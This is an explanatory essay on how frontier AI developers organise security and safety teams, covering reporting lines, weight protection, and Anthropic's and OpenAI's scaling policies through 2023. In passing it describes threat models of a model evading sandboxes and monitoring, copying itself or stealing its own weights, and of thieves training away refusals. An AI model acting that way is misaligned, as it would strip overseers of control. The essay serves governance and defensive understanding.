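# Where security teams sit in frontier AI companies, and how they relate to safety teams

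## Security teams, safety teams and reporting lines

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level. Their security teams protect the company's systems, data and models from theft, intrusion and insiders, while their safety teams study, test and limit harmful behaviour or misuse of the models. Outsiders easily confuse the two, and Spanish, for example, has one word, "seguridad", for both. The Infobae news report *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) uses it for Aleksander Madry, who had led OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks from its models, which the industry calls safety work in English.

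The executive in charge of a company's security programme is usually called the chief information security officer (CISO). Titles for safety leaders vary more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets new AI laws, lists a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness alongside the CISO. Who manages these people matters because safety teams' promises about a model depend on security teams' work.

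### What the teams do during a release

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a detailed account of one model release, Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It mostly describes tasks rather than departments, so assigning a task to safety or security staff is partly an inference from what the two jobs normally involve.

The work started from a frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules that tie safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When a model reaches one of the policy's capability thresholds, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3),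 one of its graded standards, to models that reach this threshold. ASL-3 has one set of requirements for deployment and another for security.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is safety work. Testers gave Opus 4 tasks related to weapons, including some on acquiring viruses, and outside experts red-teamed it, deliberately trying to draw out harmful behaviour. Some of those experts told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not established whether the model was over the threshold, but it could not rule that out, so it adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

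Limiting misuse is also safety work. Anthropic trained separate language models, called classifiers, to check users' messages and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons as it appears. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards and catch some of what the classifiers miss. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets past the protections), and aims to reinforce the classifiers against a new one within days or weeks.

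Security staff guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical key, write down a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, the limit slows down anyone trying to steal them, and the company hopes eventually to set it low enough that it would detect a theft before the thief had finished.

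The rest of the job is watching for intrusion, and much of it resembles security work at a bank. Staff collect logs in one place, set automatic alerts for odd activity, run intrusion-detection systems on the network and plant decoys for attackers to find. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and insiders without access to the weights. The design does not cover state attackers who specifically target the company, or insiders who have access to the weights or can request it. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range its policy had anticipated. Those employees also protect cloud infrastructure, customer data and other intellectual property, so a security team does a lot of work unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

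All the safety measures around Opus 4 assume that Anthropic controls the copy of the model in use. This is the security dependency, meaning that safety commitments about a model hold only while the developer controls its weights and systems. The classifiers and monitors run on infrastructure operated by Anthropic or its partners, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without them. The stolen model would keep its trained refusals, but Anthropic expects that further training could easily remove them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a version of the problem that can arise without theft. It gives one reason for caution about models with strong hacking skills, among others, as the risk that a model able to get around sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

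Security and safety teams share many terms, including "red team", "bug bounty", "threat model" and "monitoring", which makes company documents easy to misread. A safety red team attacks the model, mostly by talking to it, whereas a security red team attacks the company. "Cybersecurity" is the most confusing term, since it can mean defending the developer's own network or studying how well a model can hack other people's. By 2026 the two teams' work had also become more similar, because the developer's own model could be what was trying to get through a security boundary.

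### What a reporting line decides

A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team. Those managers set the team's budget, approve its hiring, rank its priorities and hear disputes it cannot settle itself. Suppose the security team wants a second approval for every use of the model weights, and researchers object to the delay. If the heads of security and research both report to the chief executive, the chief executive hears both sides. If the head of security reports to the head of engineering, who is also responsible for the launch date, the head of engineering may settle the dispute without the chief executive ever hearing of it.

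Several other arrangements resemble reporting lines but work differently. One is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders that reviews risk assessments and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decisions and provides the resources. The chief executive or designee can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, requires a safety review at each stage of a model's development before the next begins, but the resulting determinations only "may be reviewed with" the SAG. The SAG's influence therefore depends on whether leaders consult it and follow its advice, and it does not control any security budget.

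A company's policy can commit it to security measures without specifying which manager is responsible for them. OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to round-the-clock security incident response staff, regular outside audits and strict limits on access to its most capable models. It says "management" will oversee the security programme, but doesn't specify whose management.

A board committee oversees the executives and reviews their work periodically. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the board created in May 2024, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This gives them real power over a launch, but it does little to help a security manager who needs twenty more engineers this quarter, unless someone tells the committee about the shortage.

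For any developer, then, it is useful to ask three questions about the ownership of security:

1. Who sets the security requirement?
2. Who has the staff and money to meet it?
3. Who can stop work when it is not met?

A single executive might hold all three powers, but a company can easily divide them. A safety team may write a threshold that obliges the company to protect weights better, while the engineers who could improve that protection report to someone with other priorities. For example, security controls are the only specific safeguard that OpenAI's 2025 framework prescribes for models that reach its High level for speeding up AI research. A safety assessment that places a model at that level therefore creates an obligation that falls almost wholly on security staff.

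The power to stop work is the hardest to trace, as OpenAI's Astra model shows. If a model reaches the Critical level, the highest, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra's hacking ability and was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did not say which person or department made the decision. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but does not name the person who approved the restart.

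OpenAI was more specific about emergencies during a single run. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors examine the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model's release in September, confirms that the system pages people who can stop workloads. By this account, staff well below the chief executive can halt a run. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the three teams disagree, which is when the reporting lines above them would matter.

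### Where security can sit

In the most conventional arrangement, a chief information security officer (CISO) reports to either the chief executive or the head of engineering or technology. A CISO who reports to the chief executive can raise conflicts with research or product teams directly with them. Under an engineering head, security is closer to the people who build the systems it has to protect, but its funding requests compete with others in the department before anyone outside it considers them.

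A company could instead put security under its safety leadership. The same executive would then decide what security a dangerous model requires and control the staff and resources to provide it. The chief executive could still keep the power to stop work.

Separate teams can also keep separate managers and coordinate through a cross-functional process. The first Preparedness Framework, a beta version that OpenAI published in December 2023, gave the technical work to a Preparedness team and had it coordinate with the Security, Safety Systems and Superalignment teams (Superalignment was a research team concerned with controlling AI systems far more capable than people). The SAG also brings teams together in this way. A company can have such a process wherever its CISO sits, so the existence of a joint committee does not show whom the CISO reports to.

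A developer inside a larger company may get its security from the parent. Google DeepMind, for example, could draw on Google's security staff and infrastructure. The people who set a model's security requirements and the people who meet them may then have no common manager below the parent's chief executive. Independent developers have a milder form of the same problem, because they often run models on other companies' machines. Anthropic requires by contract that partners hosting its models apply equivalent security controls, but it does not manage the people who apply them.

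### What the public evidence can settle

Frontier developers rarely publish organisation charts, and outsiders have to piece reporting lines together from documents written for other purposes.

Policies are the best evidence of who holds formal decision rights, but they are a poor guide to who manages whom. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), announced on 28 May 2026, assigns responsibility for managing risk to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. Among the officers who may propose changes to the framework, it lists the CISO separately from the heads of safety and preparedness. The company also keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. It is fair to conclude that these were distinct posts and processes in May 2026, but it is unclear whether the officers shared a manager.

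Appointment notices give a name, a title and a date, but often mention a colleague rather than a manager. When Madry returned to OpenAI in October 2026, Infobae reported that he would work alongside the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the safety challenges of increasingly capable AI, which leaves unclear whether he would report to Pachocki. Job advertisements are sometimes more explicit about who the manager will be, but each describes only one vacancy and the company's plan for it on the day the advertisement appeared. Incident reports can establish who received an alert and who acted on it, which bears directly on the power to stop work, but they seldom cover budgets or hiring.

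Press accounts of internal memos and reorganisations give the closest view of the real structure, though companies contest them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied it. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams now led the work on biological and cyber risks, so they disagreed partly about what counts as disbanding. The denial was more informative than most policies, because a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not named that executive before.

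The spokesperson's statement settles the reporting line of a cybersecurity leader who studies what models can do, but the spokesperson did not mention the CISO or the staff who guard the weights. Such statements also go out of date quickly. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, held that role for about five months. The framework that lists a Head of Preparedness was two months old when, according to the Financial Times, the team broke up.

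## 2019 to August 2023: calls for stronger security and the first security heads

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI were writing about the security dependency before either OpenAI or Anthropic had a head of security. Both companies later hired one, at about the stage when any growing software company would. At Anthropic, some of the people making the argument also did the security work. Elsewhere, the argument and the hiring had little visible connection until mid-2023, when experts, the US government and Anthropic all set out what developers should do.

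### The argument from catastrophic risk

In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) made the case for working in information security to reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR). They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their careers and donations to do as much good as possible. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser both worked on such risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, but the post was not an official statement of the funder's views.

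They expected leading AI projects to attract increasingly skilled and well-funded hackers, some working for states. If a malicious or careless group stole the most advanced system, it might be the first to deploy it. Theft would also make any race between developers more intense and less stable, leaving less time for testing and for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

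Zabel and Muehlhauser also hoped that people who had spent years thinking about catastrophic risk would join developers' security teams and push from the inside for more work on preventing accidents. Such people were hard to find. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and sixteen months later it had not found one. Senior professionals said good candidates were in such demand that they could run large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual mixture of duties that did not match a recognised post such as CISO. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on catastrophic risks needed between 3 and 15 security experts at the time, mostly for AI, and that demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years.

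Ladish and Heim (2022) took up the argument in May 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They too wrote for themselves rather than their employers. They mainly added an explanation of why an AI developer is so hard to defend. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and each person working on such a model has a laptop and some access to the model. The developer also depends on cloud servers, data-collection systems and a lot of software written by other people, and an attacker may need only one weak point among them.

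Ladish and Heim thought it would be difficult, but not extraordinarily so, to keep ordinary criminals out of such a company, and extremely difficult to keep out a capable state. They wanted developers to aim for security similar to that of national governments, and urged them to start early because security is hard to add later.

One commenter on the post saw no way to stop the best-resourced states, which could recruit insiders or compromise suppliers, and suspected that treaties or deterrence would also be needed. The commenter pointed out that espionage can sometimes reduce the danger, since a developer that learns its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners. This is a fair objection to the claim that spying always makes races worse, but it applies to spying that reveals a rival's progress and much less to stealing the weights, which gives the thief the system itself.

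Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect, was responsible for the company's information and computer security and for getting as much useful computation as possible out of its machines. On 31 March 2022, Rob Wiblin interviewed her for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. She gave two reasons for protecting model weights. The first was commercial: weights might take up only a couple of gigabytes yet cost millions of dollars to produce, which makes them attractive to steal. The second was that much AI research can be used for harm as well as good, so protecting code and weights matters more as models improve.

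DasSarma acknowledged that the more attackers a company tries to defend against, the harder it becomes for its staff to work quickly and collaborate. A reporting line helps to settle this kind of conflict. Wiblin asked whether developers should avoid training models whose theft would be disastrous. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty of securing a model was a reason not to train it, but she expected people to build such models anyway, so she thought it important to develop tools that could detect and interrupt an attack.

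She also treated the model as a possible security problem. Developers commonly tested code-writing models by running the code the models wrote, and she thought the usual test environment isolated that code poorly. She saw containing a model as similar to containing an untrusted person inside the company. On this view, security staff are responsible for part of what others call safety work.

Ladish and DasSarma were colleagues but drew different lessons from the theft of data from the chip designer Nvidia in February 2022. DasSarma thought a company of Nvidia's size probably could not have prevented it. Ladish and Heim noted that the attackers had needed relatively few resources, and argued that good security practices could have limited the attack or made it much more expensive. Both views relied on evidence from outside AI development. When Wiblin asked DasSarma about stolen AI models, she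 could not think of one, but said a victim might have kept the theft quiet.

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* recommended the field to people looking for high-impact work and directed them to the 2019 post.

### The first security heads

Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020, when it was a small research lab preparing to launch GPT-3 and an experimental API that would let outside programmers use the model. Storyboard18 (2026), reporting his resignation, called him the company's first security hire. While he was OpenAI's head of security, Knight also gave 2020 as his starting year in an interview with Omkhar Arasaratnam of the Open Source Security Foundation.

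Matthew Knight came to OpenAI from Agitator, a company he had co-founded. A biography published by SANS, a security training organisation, describes Agitator as a cybersecurity research and development startup, while The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* mentions its systems for managing radio spectrum. According to SANS, he led security, IT and privacy at OpenAI. A company with employees and customers generally needs these functions, whether or not anyone there worries about catastrophic risk. According to The Mainstream, Knight had been head of security for almost four years when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Knight would be CISO.

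At least a few OpenAI employees knew the 2019 post's argument before Knight arrived, since Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked OpenAI staff for their feedback on it. This is weak evidence that the post influenced his appointment. OpenAI was also about to launch a public service, which explains the timing at least as well.

Anthropic appointed its first CISO, Jason Clinton, in April 2023. According to his speaker biography at Databricks, a data software company, he had spent more than a decade at Google, most recently leading infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. His work there focused on "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers, often backed by states, who try to stay inside a network for a long time. Ladish and Heim worried most about this kind of attacker. Anthropic had released its Claude model the month before Clinton's appointment and, like OpenAI in 2020, was beginning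 to serve customers.

The same biography lists Clinton's responsibilities as detecting and responding to attacks, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. He also promoted his organisation's work on upholding Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which did not exist when he joined, so the list cannot be a record of his original duties. OASIS (2025), a standards body, published a nearly identical biography when he stood for its board. Neither version names his manager, and Knight's biography at SANS does not name his manager either. The biographies therefore show what the two men ran, but not whether they reported to a chief executive, a head of engineering or someone else.

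It is harder to say who was in charge of security at Anthropic before Clinton. In March 2022, Wiblin introduced DasSarma as the person responsible for it. But in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk he gave after leaving the company, Ladish (2024) said that he and Ben Mann had been the only members of the security team in 2022, and that both were part time. Ladish spent some of his time trying to attract more people to the field. The two accounts are compatible if DasSarma handled security as part of running the computing infrastructure and Ladish counted only the people formally on the security team. It is unclear whether he and Mann reported to her. On either account, Anthropic had very few people whose main job was security.

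Anthropic's security team grew quickly under Clinton. By February 2024, according to Ladish, it had a few dozen members and expected to double soon. If their jobs count as work on catastrophic risk, Anthropic alone had roughly as many people doing such work as Zabel and Muehlhauser had expected the whole field to need by 2029. But many of them were presumably doing the ordinary work of protecting a fast-growing company.

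DeepMind was in a different position because Google owned it. When seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, the list published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023) included Google but did not list DeepMind separately. Google had therefore taken on the duty to protect DeepMind's unreleased weights. Its corporate security staff probably did at least some of that work, but Google's signature does not show how much, or whether DeepMind had its own security head with authority over its research systems.

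### What experts agreed on in May 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of how widely experts supported security measures and other precautions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) responded. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023.

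Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" (companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) should do. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know". Twenty of the statements were optional, so some have fewer answers.

| Statement | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Strongly agreed | Number answering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 51 |
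| Commission outside audits of models before deployment | 98.0% | 84.3% | 51 |
| Have a plan for responding to security incidents | 97.4% | 79.5% | 39 |
| Protect against state or industrial espionage | 97.4% | 71.1% | 38 |
| Share security information with other labs | 92.1% | 52.6% | 38 |
| Match security to model capabilities, eventually to intelligence-agency level | 88.2% | 58.8% | 51 |
| Require two people for critical decisions about models | 84.2% | 52.6% | 38 |
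| Comply with information security standards | 78.4% | 60.8% | 51 |
| Track all copies of powerful models' weights | 76.9% | 46.2% | 39 |

Support for protection against espionage (37 of 38 respondents) was almost as broad as support for testing models for dangerous capabilities (50 of 51). But respondents agreed less strongly with the security measures, and the difference grew as those measures became more specific. The figure for standards was lower partly because the statement gave two technical standards as examples, and 13.7% of respondents answered "I don't know". Among those who gave an opinion, about 91% agreed.

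On average, lab employees were more favourable than others to the 50 statements as a whole, but less favourable to security at the level of an intelligence agency. Their average rating for it was 1.28 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.73 among people from civil society. The groups were small, and Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them on any single statement. Still, the pattern fits DasSarma's remark about the burden of security, since lab employees would have to work under the restrictions.

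Respondents did not have to choose between measures or weigh their trade-offs, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement. They had also picked people mainly for their expertise in AGI safety and governance. The results therefore show that this community, including many people inside the labs, accepted the case for strong security, but not how much money or speed its members would have given up for it. Luke Muehlhauser was among the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, as was Jason Clinton, who had been at Anthropic for only a few weeks.

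In the survey, 86.3% of respondents agreed that a lab should have an internal audit team, independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board, to check how well it manages risk. The survey also included a statement that labs should have a chief risk officer. None of the 50 statements covered whom a security head should report to or what budget they should have.

### The White House commitments and Anthropic's proposals

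Two months later, the US government asked companies for more definite promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out eight voluntary commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted on 21 July. In the third, each company promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

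The commitment required a company to let only employees whose jobs needed it access the weights, and to run an insider-threat detection programme as strong as the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets. The company also had to store the weights and work with them in an "appropriately secure environment". These promises covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, so they excluded existing models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

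Because the standard was to treat weights like other trade secrets, its strictness depended heavily on how well each company already guarded those secrets. The text also called the weights "core intellectual property", a commercial reason for protecting them, although its introduction mentioned national security too. A company could accept the commitment without agreeing with anything Zabel and Muehlhauser had written about catastrophe.

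The document made the companies responsible for these commitments but did not assign the duty to a CISO, a safety leader or a board. The public reports it asked for were to cover the models' abilities, limitations and safety tests, but not the protection of their weights. It committed companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" but included no similar commitment for security teams. The White House intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same ground, and described them as a first step towards binding rules.

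Anthropic said in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, that it had advocated for these commitments as well as joining them. A day earlier, its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) had gone well beyond them, arguing that developers must secure advanced models and research to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies".

The post's central recommendation was two-party control, which requires a second person's approval, for every system that a company uses to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Anthropic later used this kind of control to guard Claude Opus 4's weights. According to the post, large technology companies already used it to defend against their most advanced attackers and to limit the risk from insiders, and smaller AI labs could afford it too. Clinton had recently arrived from Google and would have known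 such practices, but it is unclear whether he shaped the recommendation.

The post also recommended two existing sets of rules for building software securely: the Secure Software Development Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Applying both to AI would create a record of how a company built a model and make it possible to trace a deployed model to its developer. Anthropic said it was still putting these measures in place, so the post was partly a plan for its own security staff.

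Anthropic proposed that governments press other companies to adopt these practices by requiring them in contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. A 2021 executive order had led to similar purchasing rules for software, and Anthropic credited the order with pushing the industry to invest heavily. Many developers ran their models on American cloud services, so rules for those providers would reach much of the market before any new law did. Anthropic also wanted governments to treat AI developers somewhat like banks and other critical infrastructure, with closer sharing of information about threats.

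The post therefore assigned work to laboratories and governments, but not to any particular executive within a laboratory. In the conclusion, Anthropic admitted that companies can be tempted to give security a lower priority when all is going well, and that security sometimes interferes with productivity. It said creative solutions could limit the disruption, but did not discuss who would decide between security and productivity when they could not.

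### Who asked for security and who could provide it

Up to August 2023, most calls for stronger security came from people who did not run security teams. Zabel and Muehlhauser worked for a funder, but this gave them limited influence because they worried about pressuring grantees to work with a security expert they did not trust. Heim and the people who wrote the survey were researchers. The White House had more influence, but the promises it obtained let companies decide how to keep them.

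The security staff and budgets were inside the companies, under Knight at OpenAI and Clinton at Anthropic, while DeepMind probably relied to a large extent on Google. Anthropic was the exception to this division, since DasSarma and Ladish had publicly argued for better security while working on it, and the company was calling for stricter rules by the time it had a CISO. Even so, Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team consisted of two part-time employees when he co-wrote his appeal for security against states.

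No company had publicly given anyone the power to stop work over poor security. In the May survey, 92.2% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey included no statement about pausing because a lab could not protect the model it was training.

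## September to December 2023: security enters Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

In the last four months of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a frontier safety policy that tied security for model weights to what a model could do. The White House commitments, which both companies had accepted in July, covered unreleased weights regardless of test results. Under the new policies, the companies had to meet a security requirement if testing revealed a dangerous ability, and Anthropic promised to stop training if it could not do so.

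Both policies referred to the work of ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, which had examined early versions of GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* that the centre found those versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources.

### The ARC Evals template

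ARC Evals (now METR) posted *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. In such a policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it can handle with its current protective measures, and when it would stop deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improved. ARC Evals listed five components that a policy should have: limits on capabilities, protections, evaluations that give early warning, a response if a model passes a limit, and accountability for carrying out the rest.

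One of ARC Evals' examples was a model that could guide would-be terrorists through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users, including its own employees, from getting that help. It would also need security strong enough to be confident that nobody could steal the weights and get around the restrictions. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

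Poor security would therefore stop a company from training models of that kind, while poor misuse controls would only stop it from releasing them.

ARC Evals' other example was autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. A developer would need very good information security to handle such a model, because the weights might be stolen by an intruder or "potentially even by the model itself". ARC Evals thought that reliable alignment might eventually provide some of this protection. Until then, security staff would guard against a danger that alignment researchers also studied. For still more extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, ARC Evals expected that adequate protection might require major advances in the basic science of both AI safety and information security. A developer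 might have to commit to an indefinite pause in the meantime.

The post assigned these duties to "an AI developer" and not to any particular executive. Its accountability component covered outside verification, criticism by third parties and protection against rushed changes to the policy. It did not discuss who should run security or pay for it.

Some readers worried that people would see such policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate pause in AI development. In response, ARC Evals edited the post on 26 October to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. It said in a footnote that views on pauses varied among its staff. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had defended the approach on 14 October in a LessWrong post titled "RSPs are pauses done right".

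ARC Evals worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that developers could write an exception into their policies. A developer that judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high, and had exhausted other ways of reducing that risk, might in some scenarios continue scaling, provided it told its employees, board and government that its scaling was no longer safe. Under this exception, a company whose security had fallen behind could keep training if it met these conditions.

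### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0

Anthropic, which had been working with ARC Evals, put its own policy into effect on 19 September, a week before the template appeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) describes its commitments as designed in the spirit of the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating that framework.

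Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level has deployment measures, which cover the risks of using a model, and containment measures, which cover the risks of merely possessing one. Containment risks include theft of the model's weights and the model's escape during internal use. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a later commentary, noted that the next version of the policy dropped this wider idea of containment and covered only security.

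Most of the containment measures were security measures. The table shows which attackers they were meant to stop and some of the controls Anthropic listed. Each level also required all the measures from the level below.

| Level | Attackers the security should stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2: Claude 2 and similar models | Opportunistic attackers | Access tied to job roles; approved systems for storing weights; supplier reviews; security training; bug bounties; outside reviews |
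| ASL-3: the next level of risk | Non-state attackers, with theft made expensive for states | Central storage of weights; access through managed interfaces instead of downloads; approval by more than one person; decoys; a dedicated security red team |
| ASL-4: an early guess | States, even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself | Physical security of the kind intelligence agencies use; software protection suited to top-secret information; new security research |

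The ASL-2 measures included everything the White House commitments required for weights. Anthropic did not believe that possessing then-current models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so at this level it protected weights as core intellectual property. At ASL-3 the reason changed to preventing catastrophe. "Non-state attackers" meant hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, except for about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to make theft expensive for states, but not to prevent it. When it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed for less, excluding states that specifically targeted the company.

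Some of the ASL-3 controls depended on budgets, including "funding for substantial capacity" and a "dedicated, resourced security red team" with continuing access to the company's designs and code. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be difficult, to need substantial investment and perhaps to become relevant within a year or two. It had begun work on them but had not yet fully restricted employees' access to code, which it said it aimed to do before ASL-3.

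Anthropic based the controls on a forthcoming report about securing model weights, by Sella Nevo of the US research organisation RAND, Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs and others. Anthropic called its list a summary and promised a fuller one after RAND published the report. The ASL-3 list also repeated much of what Anthropic had recommended in July.

The definition of an ASL-3 model also took theft into account. A model qualified if it had dangerous abilities immediately, or if further work costing less than 1% of its original training could bring them out. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for less than that. Safety staff could therefore make a model safer to release by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, but the containment rules would still require the same level of security.

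### What Anthropic would pause, and who would decide

Anthropic committed to testing its models for the next level's capabilities each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold. It would also test every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern, which would leave some room for the model to improve between tests.

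If a model triggered a warning and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model. What happened next depended on the findings:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and implemented its containment measures.
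- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. "Stakeholders including the CISO and CEO" would then meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

The policy mentioned the CISO only in the last case. Jason Clinton, who held the post, would have taken part in a decision about destroying a model, but the policy gave him no stated role in the ordinary decision to pause or resume training.

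Under Anthropic's policy, if a model reached the ASL-3 warning level while employees could still download its weights, training would have to stop until engineers had built the managed interfaces that ASL-3 required. This rule is strong because it makes unfinished security work a reason to stop the company's main project. But Anthropic wrote the pause commitments in the first person plural, as promises by the company, and did not specify who would give the order to stop.

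Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and to use the pause to put the missing security or other measures in place. The one exception was that it might loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments, if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would make the case for doing so publicly as far as possible.

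The policy made a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that Anthropic carried out its commitments properly. Every quarter the officer would report on progress, including any deficiencies, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. These reports were the closest equivalent to certifying compliance, although the officer did not have to sign anything before a training run. The policy did not name the officer or place the role in a safety, security or legal team. It also gave the officer no explicit power to stop training or direct security engineers.

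Changes to the policy needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first. The policy does not record who approved version 1.0, though presumably the board did. It names no author at Anthropic, but it acknowledges advice from ARC Evals and consultation with the researchers who wrote the RAND report, so outsiders from both safety and security helped shape it.

### The UK government's nine processes

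Before hosting an AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked several leading AI companies to outline their policies in nine areas. It published its own guide to those areas, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on 27 October.

The guide lists "responsible capability scaling" first and "security controls including securing model weights" fourth. Anthropic had put dangerous capabilities and the security they required into one policy, but the UK put them in separate chapters, partly because security was one of six processes that companies had already accepted in July, while the guide added capability scaling.

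The two chapters still depended on each other. The UK recommended that developers commit in advance to specific protections at each risk threshold, and prepare to pause if those protections were not in place. The protections could come from any of the other chapters. For example, a developer might need stronger information security before its own staff used a model, because merely possessing some models could be dangerous if outsiders were able to obtain the weights.

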